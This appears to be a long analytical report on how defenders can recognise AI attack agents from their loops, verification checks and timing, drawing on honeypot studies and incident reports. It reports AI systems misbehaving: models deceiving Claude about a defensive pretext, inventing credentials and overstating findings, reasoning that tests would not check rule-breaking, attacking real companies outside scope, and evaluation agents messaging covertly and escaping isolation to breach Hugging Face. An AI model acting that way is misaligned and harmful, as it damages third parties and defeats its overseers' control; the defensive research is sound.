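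Agents can get stuck in loops, repeating a failed action, because an error like "request failed" adds almost no information. The prompt stays nearly the same as before the failure, and so does the most probable next action. Deng and colleagues ran their first tests at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness that might break a loop. They mention trial-and-error loops in the older systems but don't count them.

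Their example of a dead end is a practice machine called Falafel. PentestGPT extracted scrambled passwords from its database and tried to crack them. It failed 47 times with different word lists and rules. The format of one hash pointed to a flaw in how the site compared passwords, which would have made cracking unnecessary, but PentestGPT never considered it. An observer would have seen parameters changing after every failure, which looks like adaptation, while the plan stayed the same. (Much of this cracking would happen on the attacker's own machine, so a victim might see only a long silence.)

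How long an agent persists with one path depends heavily on its harness. Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2, which estimates how difficult each path is and uses the estimate to decide when to leave it. Across the 13 single machines, the original PentestGPT took an average of 12.4 steps down a path before pivoting, while PentestGPT v2 took 5.1. The new version also made 2.6 successful pivots per machine, compared with 0.4 for the original. The comparison is imperfect because the original was designed to advise a human operator.

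The estimate is a weighted sum:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence that the path will work, C is the share of the prompt's capacity already in use, and S is the success rate on the path so far. The agent does more reconnaissance if the score is above 0.6 and attempts an exploit if it is below 0.3. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent abandons the path.

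For example, the longest open path (H = 1) might be supported only by a speculative idea (E = 0.3), with a smoothed success rate S of 0.2 after three failures in a row. If the prompt is half full, the score is 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.77, and the path stays open. If the prompt is 70% full, the score is 0.81 and the agent can drop the path. The target behaved identically in both cases, so a defender may not find the cause of a pivot in the target's last reply.

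A rule like this can also make an agent give up too early. PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines, which ran an undocumented game protocol. The agent correctly identified the service as worth attacking, but dropped this only promising path after trying three times to find a flaw by sending it unusual input. The agent in Unit 42's logs also moved on quickly. "Agents persist on dead ends" is therefore a poor generalisation.

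The percentages don't show how often agents make these mistakes overall, because the 200 records include only failed attempts. All of the models are also now old, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of mistake than about their current frequency.

Defenders can try to exploit agents' persistence after failure. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests in which deceptive text led agents towards decoys and dead ends. The text cut the agents' success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

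### A quick correction can solve the wrong problem

JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server in July with a compiled ransomware program. The attacker tried to download the program, and a check showed that the file had not arrived. Over the next five and a half minutes, the attacker produced seven versions of a set of scripts meant to break out of the container (an isolated environment for running software) and run the ransomware on the underlying machine.

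Clark (2026) says in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that each version corrected a specific failure in the one before. Some changes are easy to follow. For example, an early version relied on a fixed process number, and a later one looked up the number when it ran. Clark's timeline lists the changes but not the errors that prompted them, so it is hard to check how specific each correction was.

Clark also presents the move from downloading the program to building an escape as a sign of an agent. The attacker may have misdiagnosed the failed download. When Sysdig's researchers retrieved the ransomware from the attacker's server, they found it under a slightly different file name, and the address the attacker had used returned "not found". If the server was already set up that way during the attack, the attacker only had to correct the name. The final script also tried to copy the program from the folder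 where the failed download should have put it, and Clark doesn't explain how the program could have got there.

A person who saw the download fail would probably check the address first, especially if they had set up the server. The session instead contains several minutes of skilled workarounds for what may have been a wrong file name, which fits a model that didn't know what its operator had named the file. However, this is only one session, and a person can also overlook a typo.

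### How investigators concluded that a model was in charge

Sysdig never saw JADEPUFFER's prompt or configuration, so Clark had to infer from its behaviour that a model was involved, and gives four grounds. The throwaway code contained long explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write for a command they will use once. The attacker made fast, specific corrections. In sessions weeks apart, it acted on ordinary written text that the target presented. The ransom note also gave a Bitcoin address that is a standard example in developer documentation, which a model might have reproduced from its training data.

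Clark concedes that the address is weak evidence because it also belongs to a working wallet that the operator might control. The explanations in the code are good evidence that a model wrote it, but they don't show when. A person could have asked a chatbot for the scripts the week before. The corrections are better evidence of timing because they were made in response to events during the attack. Clark also cites the volume of code, more than 600 distinct pieces in a short period.

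Symantec set up a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service, which criminals look for so that they can run a model at someone else's expense. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators of one attack agent sent the honeypot their entire working prompt because they expected a real model to carry it out. The prompt told the model to scan for targets, break into them, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and the request defined about 74 tools.

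The instructions assigned the planning to a model, so Symantec didn't have to infer the model's role from the pattern of commands. But Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools. The published accounts therefore include no failed actions, error messages or recoveries. They show what the operators wanted the agent to do, so the case is not evidence of how agents adapt. The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions, and nobody observed a run of that length.

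A decoy that kept behaving like a real system could reveal more, because its owner might see both the errors and the requests that follow them, much as a model provider does.

### Could malware or a person do the same?

None of Sysdig's reports compares JADEPUFFER with a control group of people or well-written malware, so the inference that its quick, specific corrections came from an AI agent rests on argument.

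Malware with many prewritten fallbacks is harder to rule out than it first appears, because a careful programmer could anticipate most of JADEPUFFER's problems individually. A program can accept both JSON and XML, try a second way of computing a hash, or drop token forgery when the default key fails. Clark similarly concedes in *AI agent at the wheel* that any one sign of an agent could also come from a well-engineered script. If the program runs on the attacker's machine and sends over only one piece of code at a time, the victim can't inspect it to settle the question.

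Several corrections are weaker evidence of an agent than they seem, because they aren't independent. A programmer who prepared malware for one of these failures probably prepared it for the others. If each correction is twice as likely from an agent as from malware with good fallbacks, three independent corrections would give a likelihood ratio of 8, but the true ratio would be lower. It is more useful to consider whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. Malware could easily include a response to a refused login, but it is much less likely to include one for a quirk of a single company's system.

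A honeypot owner can create such a quirk deliberately. For example, a decoy could require the name of a fictional department before each username and explain this rule only in an error message. A login that follows the rule must then come from something that understood the message. Clark's evidence about written text works this way, although the report does not reveal the text. Such a test would rule out nearly all conventional malware, but a person could also pass it.

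Speed is the main argument that the operator was not a person. Clark says that a human would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write a 15-line fix. That seems right for someone starting from nothing, but a skilled intruder with prepared scripts could notice a failed login and launch an alternative method in that time, and the JADEPUFFER fix was a fairly ordinary way to recreate an account. A person would find it much harder to keep up that pace through hundreds of pieces of code, with new problems each time, so the whole session is much better evidence than the 31-second fix.

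The hardest alternative to rule out is a person working with an AI agent. The security company Trend Micro describes an operator who needed to replace the servers that controlled infected machines. The operator had an AI summarise the old system in a two-page file, including how to troubleshoot it, and then launched Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, with a short instruction to study the move. An agent used this way could fix an error within seconds while its operator watched and chose the next task, and the victim's log would show the fix but not the operator.

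Quick, specific corrections are good evidence that a model was choosing the steps during that part of an intrusion, especially when they continue through many unfamiliar failures. They are weak evidence that no human was involved, and they aren't evidence of an attack, since a coding assistant repairing a failed build makes the same kind of corrections. Elastic recommends using behavioural signs of an agent as context for other alerts, such as those for credential theft, and not blocking activity based on those signs alone.

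## Verification steps: checking whether access works

An agent can only correct a failure that it notices. The JADEPUFFER attacker tried to log in to its new administrator account and discovered that the account was broken. That login attempt was a verification step, an action taken to check whether an earlier action worked. Intruders make five main kinds of check.

| Check | What the intruder learns | Typical trace |
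|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which account it now holds | An identity query in a cloud audit log, or a process record for a command that prints the current user |
| Permissions | What that account may do | A permission query in an audit log, or a burst of requests, some of them refused |
| Credential | Whether a password or key works | A login or API call, successful or refused, often from a new address |
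| Change | Whether an edit took effect | A read of the same object soon after a write |
| Transfer | Whether copied data or a program arrived | A file listing or size check on the receiving machine |

Identity and permission checks are the easiest to find because cloud platforms have dedicated requests for them. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, the GetCallerIdentity request returns the account behind a key and leaves an entry in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, SelfSubjectRulesReview lists what the current account may do. Legitimate software also makes these requests all the time. Elastic has detection rules for both kinds of request, but they mostly flag cases where something about the requester is new, such as an account that has never made the request before or an unfamiliar client.

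Credential tests are harder to recognise because a login both tests a password and uses it. If a visitor tries one password on six services and then does nothing on five of them, it was probably testing. A reread appears only if the owner records reads, and CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual stored files by default. Checks on stolen data often happen on the attacker's own machine, where the victim has no records. Many checks also leave no separate trace, because the reply to a request already confirms that it worked. (Kubernetes even accepts dry-run requests, which test an action without performing it.)

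### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of a model checking whether its access works in real intrusions is the campaign by GTG-1002, the espionage group mentioned earlier. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

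The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. The framework split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and it was helping with defensive testing. The framework's own code tracked the attack and controlled when it moved to the next phase, subject to human approval at certain points.

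| Phase | Claude's work | The operators' work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and set up the deception |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped services and networks, for several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding flaws | Wrote exploits and tested them | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Extracted credentials, tested them and mapped what each could reach | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
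| Data collection | Searched databases, created a backdoor account and sorted data by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded services, credentials and progress in structured files | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The announcement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.)

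The campaign used at least two kinds of automated check. To test an exploit, Claude could make the target contact a server the attackers controlled. If the server received the message, the exploit had worked. A victim could see an unexplained outgoing connection. To test credentials, Claude tried them systematically against internal APIs, databases, container registries and logging systems, and worked out which ones gave access to which services. In a victim's logs, this would look like one account appearing on many systems in a short time.

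Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to check every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An invented credential may leave a trace, such as a failed login to an account that never existed. But password-guessing scripts also produce many such failures, so one failed login would prove little. Anthropic doesn't say how many false claims the system made or how much of the validation people did. It also hasn't published logs from the targets, so outsiders can't calculate how often the system checked its work.

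### Why an agent might check more

The simplest reason for an agent to check its access is that its instructions require proof. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that lets an agent call a flaw verified only if it has concrete, reproducible evidence, including a normal request for comparison where that makes sense. An operator can put the same requirement into every run. A person may be just as careful at first but is likely to get tired or confident and start skipping checks, so an agent's checks could be more uniform even if they aren't more frequent.

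Training may also encourage models to check their work. Developers often train them on tasks that a program can grade, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and a model that checks before finishing should score better. But the model may instead learn to satisfy the grader. As part of *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in the training of its Claude Mythos 5 model. It flagged roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes, and in 42% of these the model's excuse for breaking a rule was that the tests wouldn't check it. It is therefore unclear whether graded training makes models check more during an intrusion.

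Agents also check access because models may invent results. A designer can have the harness test every password before the attack continues, in case the model made one up. A failed login can also show the model that its earlier claim was wrong. Checking is quick, since an identity query takes seconds. The agent may also need to check again which account it holds after the harness replaces a long history with a summary.

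### Why an agent might check less

Agents often accept weak evidence that their access works. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three penetration-testing systems on 20 known flaws, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and audited all 360 runs by hand. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of these were valid. In one run, PentestGPT tried to make a server return the name of its current user, a standard identity check. The server returned an error, but PentestGPT carried on as if it could run commands there.

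About half of the 291 failed runs contained a mistaken judgement of success. With GPT-5.1, the rate was 7% for PentestGPT, 42% for PentestAgent and 90% for EnIGMA. With GPT-4.1, PentestGPT's rate was higher, at 32%, and EnIGMA's was lower, at 81%. The harness seems to matter at least as much as the model here. The person operating PentestGPT in this study only ran its commands and returned the output. Both models are old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

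Instructions to verify don't always help. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* reports tests of attack agents whose prompt told them to distrust convenient shortcuts and check them against the application. One of them, ARTEX, still reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In 20 of those cases, it had no working exploit.

A log full of checks may come from an agent that is failing to verify anything. Chen and colleagues ran five models against Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate flaws. In half the 450 runs, a proxy altered some of the shop's replies after the shop had processed the request. One flaw let an agent log in by putting database commands into the login form. When this worked, the proxy replaced the shop's reply with a message that the email or password was invalid.

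The agents properly verified this type of flaw in 44% of runs with unaltered replies but in none with altered replies, even though another way to confirm it remained open. After the first altered reply, they kept trying, taking a median of 14 more actions than in the matched unaltered runs and repeating themselves more. In a smaller test, doubling the time limit didn't restore their success.

A defender can therefore make an attacker check more by hiding the evidence that an attack worked. The experiment had no human testers, and a person who received the same false message might well keep probing too.

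### Working access and permitted access

An agent can confirm that a password works without checking whether it is allowed to use it. Four accidents during Anthropic's security tests illustrate the difference. The models were playing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a target machine to find hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

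In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Its reasoning shows that it knew the website was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

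Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model kept describing the internet as simulated and never systematically tested whether it was. Anthropic later showed the tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

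After its assigned target shut down, an internal research model tested whether the internet was real. It examined security certificates and response times, among other things, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It then broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but this may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

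An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It eventually entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. Its reasoning contained nothing about whether it was authorised to do this.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the accidents as it learned more. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) covered the first three and attributed them more to the test set-up than to the models. In it, Anthropic also took some encouragement from the research model's decision to stop. The September assessment, which added the Opus 4.6 case, found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models and said that the July account had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

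The models were good at finding access that worked, but they mostly didn't consider whether they had permission to use it, or judged this badly. A victim would have trouble using this to identify an AI agent. The victim's logs can record a password test, but a model may consider whether a company is in scope only in its reasoning. A human criminal also has no reason to check for permission, so the absence of a check isn't evidence of an agent. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

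A clear notice may prevent some accidents of this kind. Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with a banner in the target's output stating that access was not permitted. The model acted against the target in about 23% of these replays, compared with 69% without the banner, and most of the actions it still took only read data. The test covered one model and used an edited transcript, and a malicious operator could tell an agent to ignore such notices.

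### Do people check any less?

Human intruders routinely make identity checks. Someone who has just broken into an unfamiliar machine needs to know which account they have before deciding what to do next. ATT&CK listed this behaviour as System Owner/User Discovery long before attack agents existed. Malware can make the same check with a single line of code.

An identity query is therefore very weak evidence that an intruder is an agent rather than a person. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of agents and 80% of people make one soon after getting in. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a defender who thought there was a 10% chance that the intruder was an agent would raise it to only about 12% after seeing the query.

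The pattern of checks over a whole session could be more informative. An agent might reread every setting it changes, while a person might do so only when something looks wrong. But Yu and colleagues' results suggest that agents differ a lot from one another, so a regular pattern may be a better sign of a particular harness than of agents in general.

No published study seems to measure whether agents check their access more often, or more uniformly, than human intruders do. *Beyond Automation* (2026) comes closest, but it studies people who use a language model for penetration testing. One participant asked the model to review its report, and the model found inconsistencies and reran the test. Another submitted a report that attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. As with the Gemini CLI operator, the target's log would not show that a person had prompted the rerun.

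*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers unapproved agents on company computers, argues that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. It recommends also looking for evidence of identity, such as a single program that both contacts a model service and runs commands on the machine. Like a network proxy, this approach helps mainly when the agent runs inside the organisation.

A proper comparison would give agents, skilled people and people with AI assistants the same goal and tools on identical copies of a network. It would include some silent failures, such as a request that returns "account created" without creating one, so that checking made a difference. Analysts who didn't know who had produced each log would then mark every action that the intruder could have checked, and whether a check followed before the intruder relied on the result. The verification rate for a session would be

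V = actions checked / actions that the intruder could have checked

The researchers would also need to measure how V changed during the session. An agent that checked 6 of its first 10 actions and 6 of its last 10 would have a V of 0.6, but so would a person who checked 9 of the first 10 and 3 of the last 10. Each person or agent configuration should count as one observation, because checks by the same intruder aren't independent.

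Half of the agent runs should use a prompt that requires proof that access works, and the other half should use the same prompt without that instruction. If the agents checked more than people only when given the instruction, the defender would be detecting its effect, and an attacker could remove the signal by deleting it from the prompt.

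## Timing: fast commands, pauses and parallel work

Almost every log entry has a timestamp, so a defender can measure an intruder's pace without understanding the commands. Published measurements suggest that agents are irregular but often no faster than a person typing a short command. This only partly supports a common rule of thumb, which Ballmer gives without measurements, that people are slow and irregular, scripts are fast and regular, and agents are fast but irregular.

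### Where an agent's rhythm comes from

An agent working alone is usually either generating its next request or waiting for a tool. The gap between two requests that reach the target is roughly

gap = w + n/v + t + d

Here w is the wait before the model's output starts, n is the output length in tokens (short pieces of text), v is the model's speed in tokens per second, t is the time the tool takes, and d is the network delay.

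*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured most of these quantities in ordinary programming work, across about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median step produced 214 tokens. For Codex, the paper estimated the wait before output (w) at 3.1 seconds and the output speed (v) at 61.3 tokens per second, so a typical step would take about 3.1 + 214/61.3 = 6.6 seconds before any tool runs. This figure is rough because it combines separate medians, and the 214 tokens cover both products. The prompts also contained a median of about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, so an attack agent with a short history might respond sooner.

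Tool calls vary much more in duration. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that reading a file took under half a second, a shell command averaged 4 to 6 seconds, and handing work to a sub-agent took about 18 seconds. In Zhu and colleagues' data, tool calls lasted from milliseconds to hours. Only 4% took more than a minute, but these made up 85% of all tool time. An agent's log should therefore contain many gaps of a few seconds and a few very long ones.

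The machine-speed activity happens inside single tool calls. If the model launches a scanner or writes a short program, that program can send hundreds of requests before the model does anything else. Traffic to the target comes in a burst, followed by a pause while the model processes the results, then perhaps another burst. The session on Candela's honeypot had such bursts.

A simple average can hide the pauses. Suppose an agent runs a scan that sends 1,000 requests in 10 seconds, then makes 20 single requests, each after a 6-second pause. The average gap is about 0.13 seconds, which looks like the timing of a script. Treating each burst as one event and measuring the pauses between events would work better.

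Parallel work hides pauses too. If three agents each send a request every 6 seconds, the combined log shows one every 2 seconds on average. GTG-1002's framework ran several sub-agents, which probably helps explain why it often sent several requests per second.

A single agent does relatively little of its work in parallel. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step. According to *SPORK* (2026), only 15 to 25% of tool calls in two sets of test tasks could run in parallel with the call before them, presumably because the rest needed its result. Constant overlap therefore suggests several agents, but an ordinary scanner that opens many connections also produces it. Separating the log by account and connection before measuring the gaps between commands helps in both cases.

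### Scripts and people

The commands in a fixed script are already chosen, so the gaps between them depend mainly on the network and on any delays the programmer wrote in. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a honeypot that recorded 21 successful logins from 21 addresses in one day. The sessions had the same command order and timing, and the analyst took this as confirmation of a fixed script. In another of the center's reports, a bot logged in, ran two commands and left after about eight seconds. A visit that short has almost no gaps to measure, so identical timing across many visits is much better evidence of a script than the timing of any one visit.

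The timing of a person's commands depends on how quickly they read, decide and type, and over longer periods on when they sleep. Thirty hours of activity without a break is unlikely to come from one person at a keyboard. But it is weak evidence of an AI agent, because scripts can run all night and a group of people can work in shifts.

Defenders seldom see attackers type, though typing ought to be the clearest sign of a human. In *Ghost Without Shell*, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) ran eleven honeypots for 15 days, all offering SSH, a standard service for logging in to a machine remotely and running commands. Of the 177,622 sessions that got past the login, 99.23% were non-interactive, meaning the visitor never opened a command line to type in. Only 0.10%, or roughly 180 sessions, were interactive.

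When a person supervises an agent, the log alternates between the agent's steady activity and the person's pauses. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the agent took an average of 4.3 minutes to complete a developer's request, then sat idle while the developer read the result and typed the next one. A person might be directing an agent in an intrusion that shows minutes of steady activity between irregular pauses, but a slow tool running on the attacker's own machine would leave similar pauses.

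### The Palisade honeypot

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) seems to be the first study to combine response time with prompt injection to look for attack agents on the public internet. Reworr and Volkov did the work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and released a first version in 2024.

A visitor that quickly follows an unexpected instruction in plain English is probably an AI agent, because a script is unlikely to follow it and a person would need longer to read it and type a reply.

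Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, an existing SSH honeypot, and planted instructions in its login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. If a visitor obeyed, the honeypot tried to extract its original prompt. To attract attackers, they gave the honeypots web addresses that suggested government defence systems, got them listed on search engines for internet-connected devices, and spread them across 10 network addresses in various countries.

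The researchers first tested the honeypot on their own GPT-4o agents. These typically replied within 1.7 seconds, so the researchers used that as the time limit.

| Source of the activity | Gaps measured | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov's test agents | 173 | 1.06 s |
| All bots on the public honeypot | 13,638 | 0.69 s |
| A suspected agent with fast responses | 37 | 1.72 s |
| A suspected agent with slow responses | 266 | 4.27 s |

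In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 potential agents (visitors that followed a planted instruction), or about one per million interactions. Reworr and Volkov describe two of the eight in detail. The fast one followed an instruction but didn't reveal its prompt. They counted it as passing the timing test with a median of 1.7 seconds, although the unrounded figure is slightly over the threshold. The slow one had many gaps of more than 10 seconds. They thought a person had probably chosen to follow the instructions, but couldn't rule out a slow agent.

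The slow session now looks more ambiguous, because its median gap is shorter than the 6.6 seconds estimated above for a Codex step. The JADEPUFFER attacker, which Sysdig concluded was an agent, took 12 seconds or more over several of its steps. A 1.7-second limit would classify both as human. That limit suited GPT-4o agents that gave short replies, but a model that reasons at length or writes a program for each step needs longer. Reworr and Volkov also report no timings from a human comparison group, so their claim that people need several seconds is based on general experience.

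The public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* later showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed agents, which had passed both tests. These counts run into December 2025. All 14 detections came from seven network addresses, and six of the detections came from two neighbouring addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

Neither set of counts is a good estimate of how common attack agents were, because nobody knows what share of real agents would have obeyed the planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such instructions.

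### Timing in harmless browsing agents

The most detailed timing data comes from harmless agents that use websites. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could be used to identify the model behind a visitor already known to be an agent. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all through the same harness. A tracker in each page recorded clicks, scrolling and key presses, and they trained a classifier on 41 features of these records.

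They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. The headline figure of 96% is the score for the easiest model to identify on one set of tasks. The macro F1, which averages the scores of all 14 models, was between 73% and 79% depending on the tasks. Guessing would give about 7%.

Timing was the most useful information for the classifier. The top features included how much the gaps between actions varied, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, the classifier's performance dropped sharply. After they retrained it on delayed sessions, it largely recovered by relying more on other features, such as where the agents clicked and which kinds of keys they pressed.

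A classifier like this might be detecting the software that serves the model instead of the model itself. To check, the researchers ran three open-weight models on two serving programs. A timing-only classifier trained on data from one program and tested on data from the other still reached a macro F1 of 80 to 85%. They didn't vary the servers' hardware or location, so the classifier could still be detecting differences in those.

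*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, with 56 undergraduates. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier that used only behaviour told the seven agents and the humans apart almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.999.

Much of this success came from details of mouse movement and typing. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people moved theirs continuously. Some agents pasted their text, and others typed with average gaps of about 10 milliseconds or less between keys. People typed much more slowly and variably. The harness seems to set much of this timing. For example, the code of an agent called Skyvern sets a 10-millisecond gap between keys, and Wang and colleagues measured 9.5 milliseconds.

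The classifier was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Even on familiar tasks, it needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best performance. They found no sign that the agents were trying to avoid detection, which an attacker might do.

### From browsing to intrusions

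The most useful general finding is that the gaps between a model's actions follow a recognisable pattern, which a defender can learn from labelled examples. The pointer and typing evidence mostly doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because an intruder on an SSH server or an API usually sends whole commands or requests, so the victim has no mouse movements or key presses to record. A website's owner could still record them if the attack agent used a real browser.

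The rhythm also depends heavily on the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell six models apart in one harness and tested them on the same models in another. Macro F1 was 10 to 21%, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses raised macro F1 to between 74% and 81%, but a defender is unlikely to have examples from an attacker's private harness. Classifiers trained on one website also did poorly on the other, with a macro F1 of 26 to 30% across the 14 models.

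Short sessions are also harder to classify. Average macro F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. Candela's whole session had 58 requests.

The recovery after retraining also offers defenders limited reassurance, because it required labelled sessions with the same kind of delay, which an attacker who slows an agent down won't supply. However, adding 10 seconds to each of 1,000 consecutive steps lengthens an intrusion by almost three hours, which gives the defender more time to respond.

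These results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, whose method gave timing a weight of zero. In their scenario, the company's hijacked agents would have mostly determined the timing, so it could be of little use in identifying who had hijacked them.

### Faster models, slow tools and network delay

Each part of the gap can change for reasons unrelated to whether an agent is in charge. If the model's side of a Codex step became ten times faster, it would take 0.66 seconds instead of 6.6, close to the 0.69-second median for all bots on the Palisade honeypot. Speed would then be better at separating agents from people but worse at separating them from scripts. The same agent may also be slower at busy times of day. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that as a server handles more requests at once, queueing replaces text generation as the main delay.

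Slow tools can make an agent look like a person, because an analyst checking the logs could easily mistake a long tool delay for a pause to read. In one set of web research tasks in *SPORK*, the median tool delay was 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% of calls took about 70 seconds or more.

Studies disagree about how much of an agent's time goes to tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model accounted for 71 to 98% of total running time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that tools took most of the time in some longer jobs, including one in which running experiments took 90%. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Neither study measured attack agents, and an intrusion could fit either pattern, since listing a folder takes milliseconds and scanning a large network can take hours.

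A defender can partly correct for slow tools by measuring the time between the end of the server's reply and the arrival of the next request. This excludes time the server spent on work the agent requested, but not time taken by tools that run on the attacker's machine, such as a password cracker.

Network delay affects every step that depends on an earlier reply. A constant delay lengthens the gap before each of these steps by the same amount, so the variation between gaps stays the same. A route through Tor or a chain of relays can add a different delay each time, which makes a regular script look irregular and agents harder to tell apart. Recorded times can be misleading even without a long route. Wang and colleagues tested another agent, Browser Use, whose code sets an 18-millisecond gap between key presses, but the website recorded an average of 5.3 milliseconds. They think the browser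 held some key presses back and then processed them in bursts.

For these reasons, any fixed threshold in seconds is unreliable. Comparing pauses within a session may work better, for example by checking whether they get longer after long or unexpected replies. A simple script's pauses shouldn't get longer, but a person also takes longer to read a longer reply, so this test would mainly help to rule out scripts.

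## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Investigators of an AI-driven intrusion usually have either the victim's records or the attacker's. For the Hugging Face intrusion, they eventually had both, along with the reasoning of the agents that carried it out. What Hugging Face inferred from the agents' behaviour can therefore be compared with what actually happened.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI used ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 tasks from a group led by the University of California, Berkeley. Each task gives a model a program with a known flaw, which the model must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure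 the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. When agents couldn't complete a task honestly, they tended to look for another way to pass.

### From a test environment to a production network

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July, they began leaving messages for one another in its folder names, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. One agent then took over a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and the agents used it as an outside base.

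Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets its users upload. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a production server return its own local files, including credentials. Later that day, agents found a way to run their own code on these servers. They moved on to the underlying machines, collected more credentials and gained administrator-level access by around midnight. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

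Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later estimated, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

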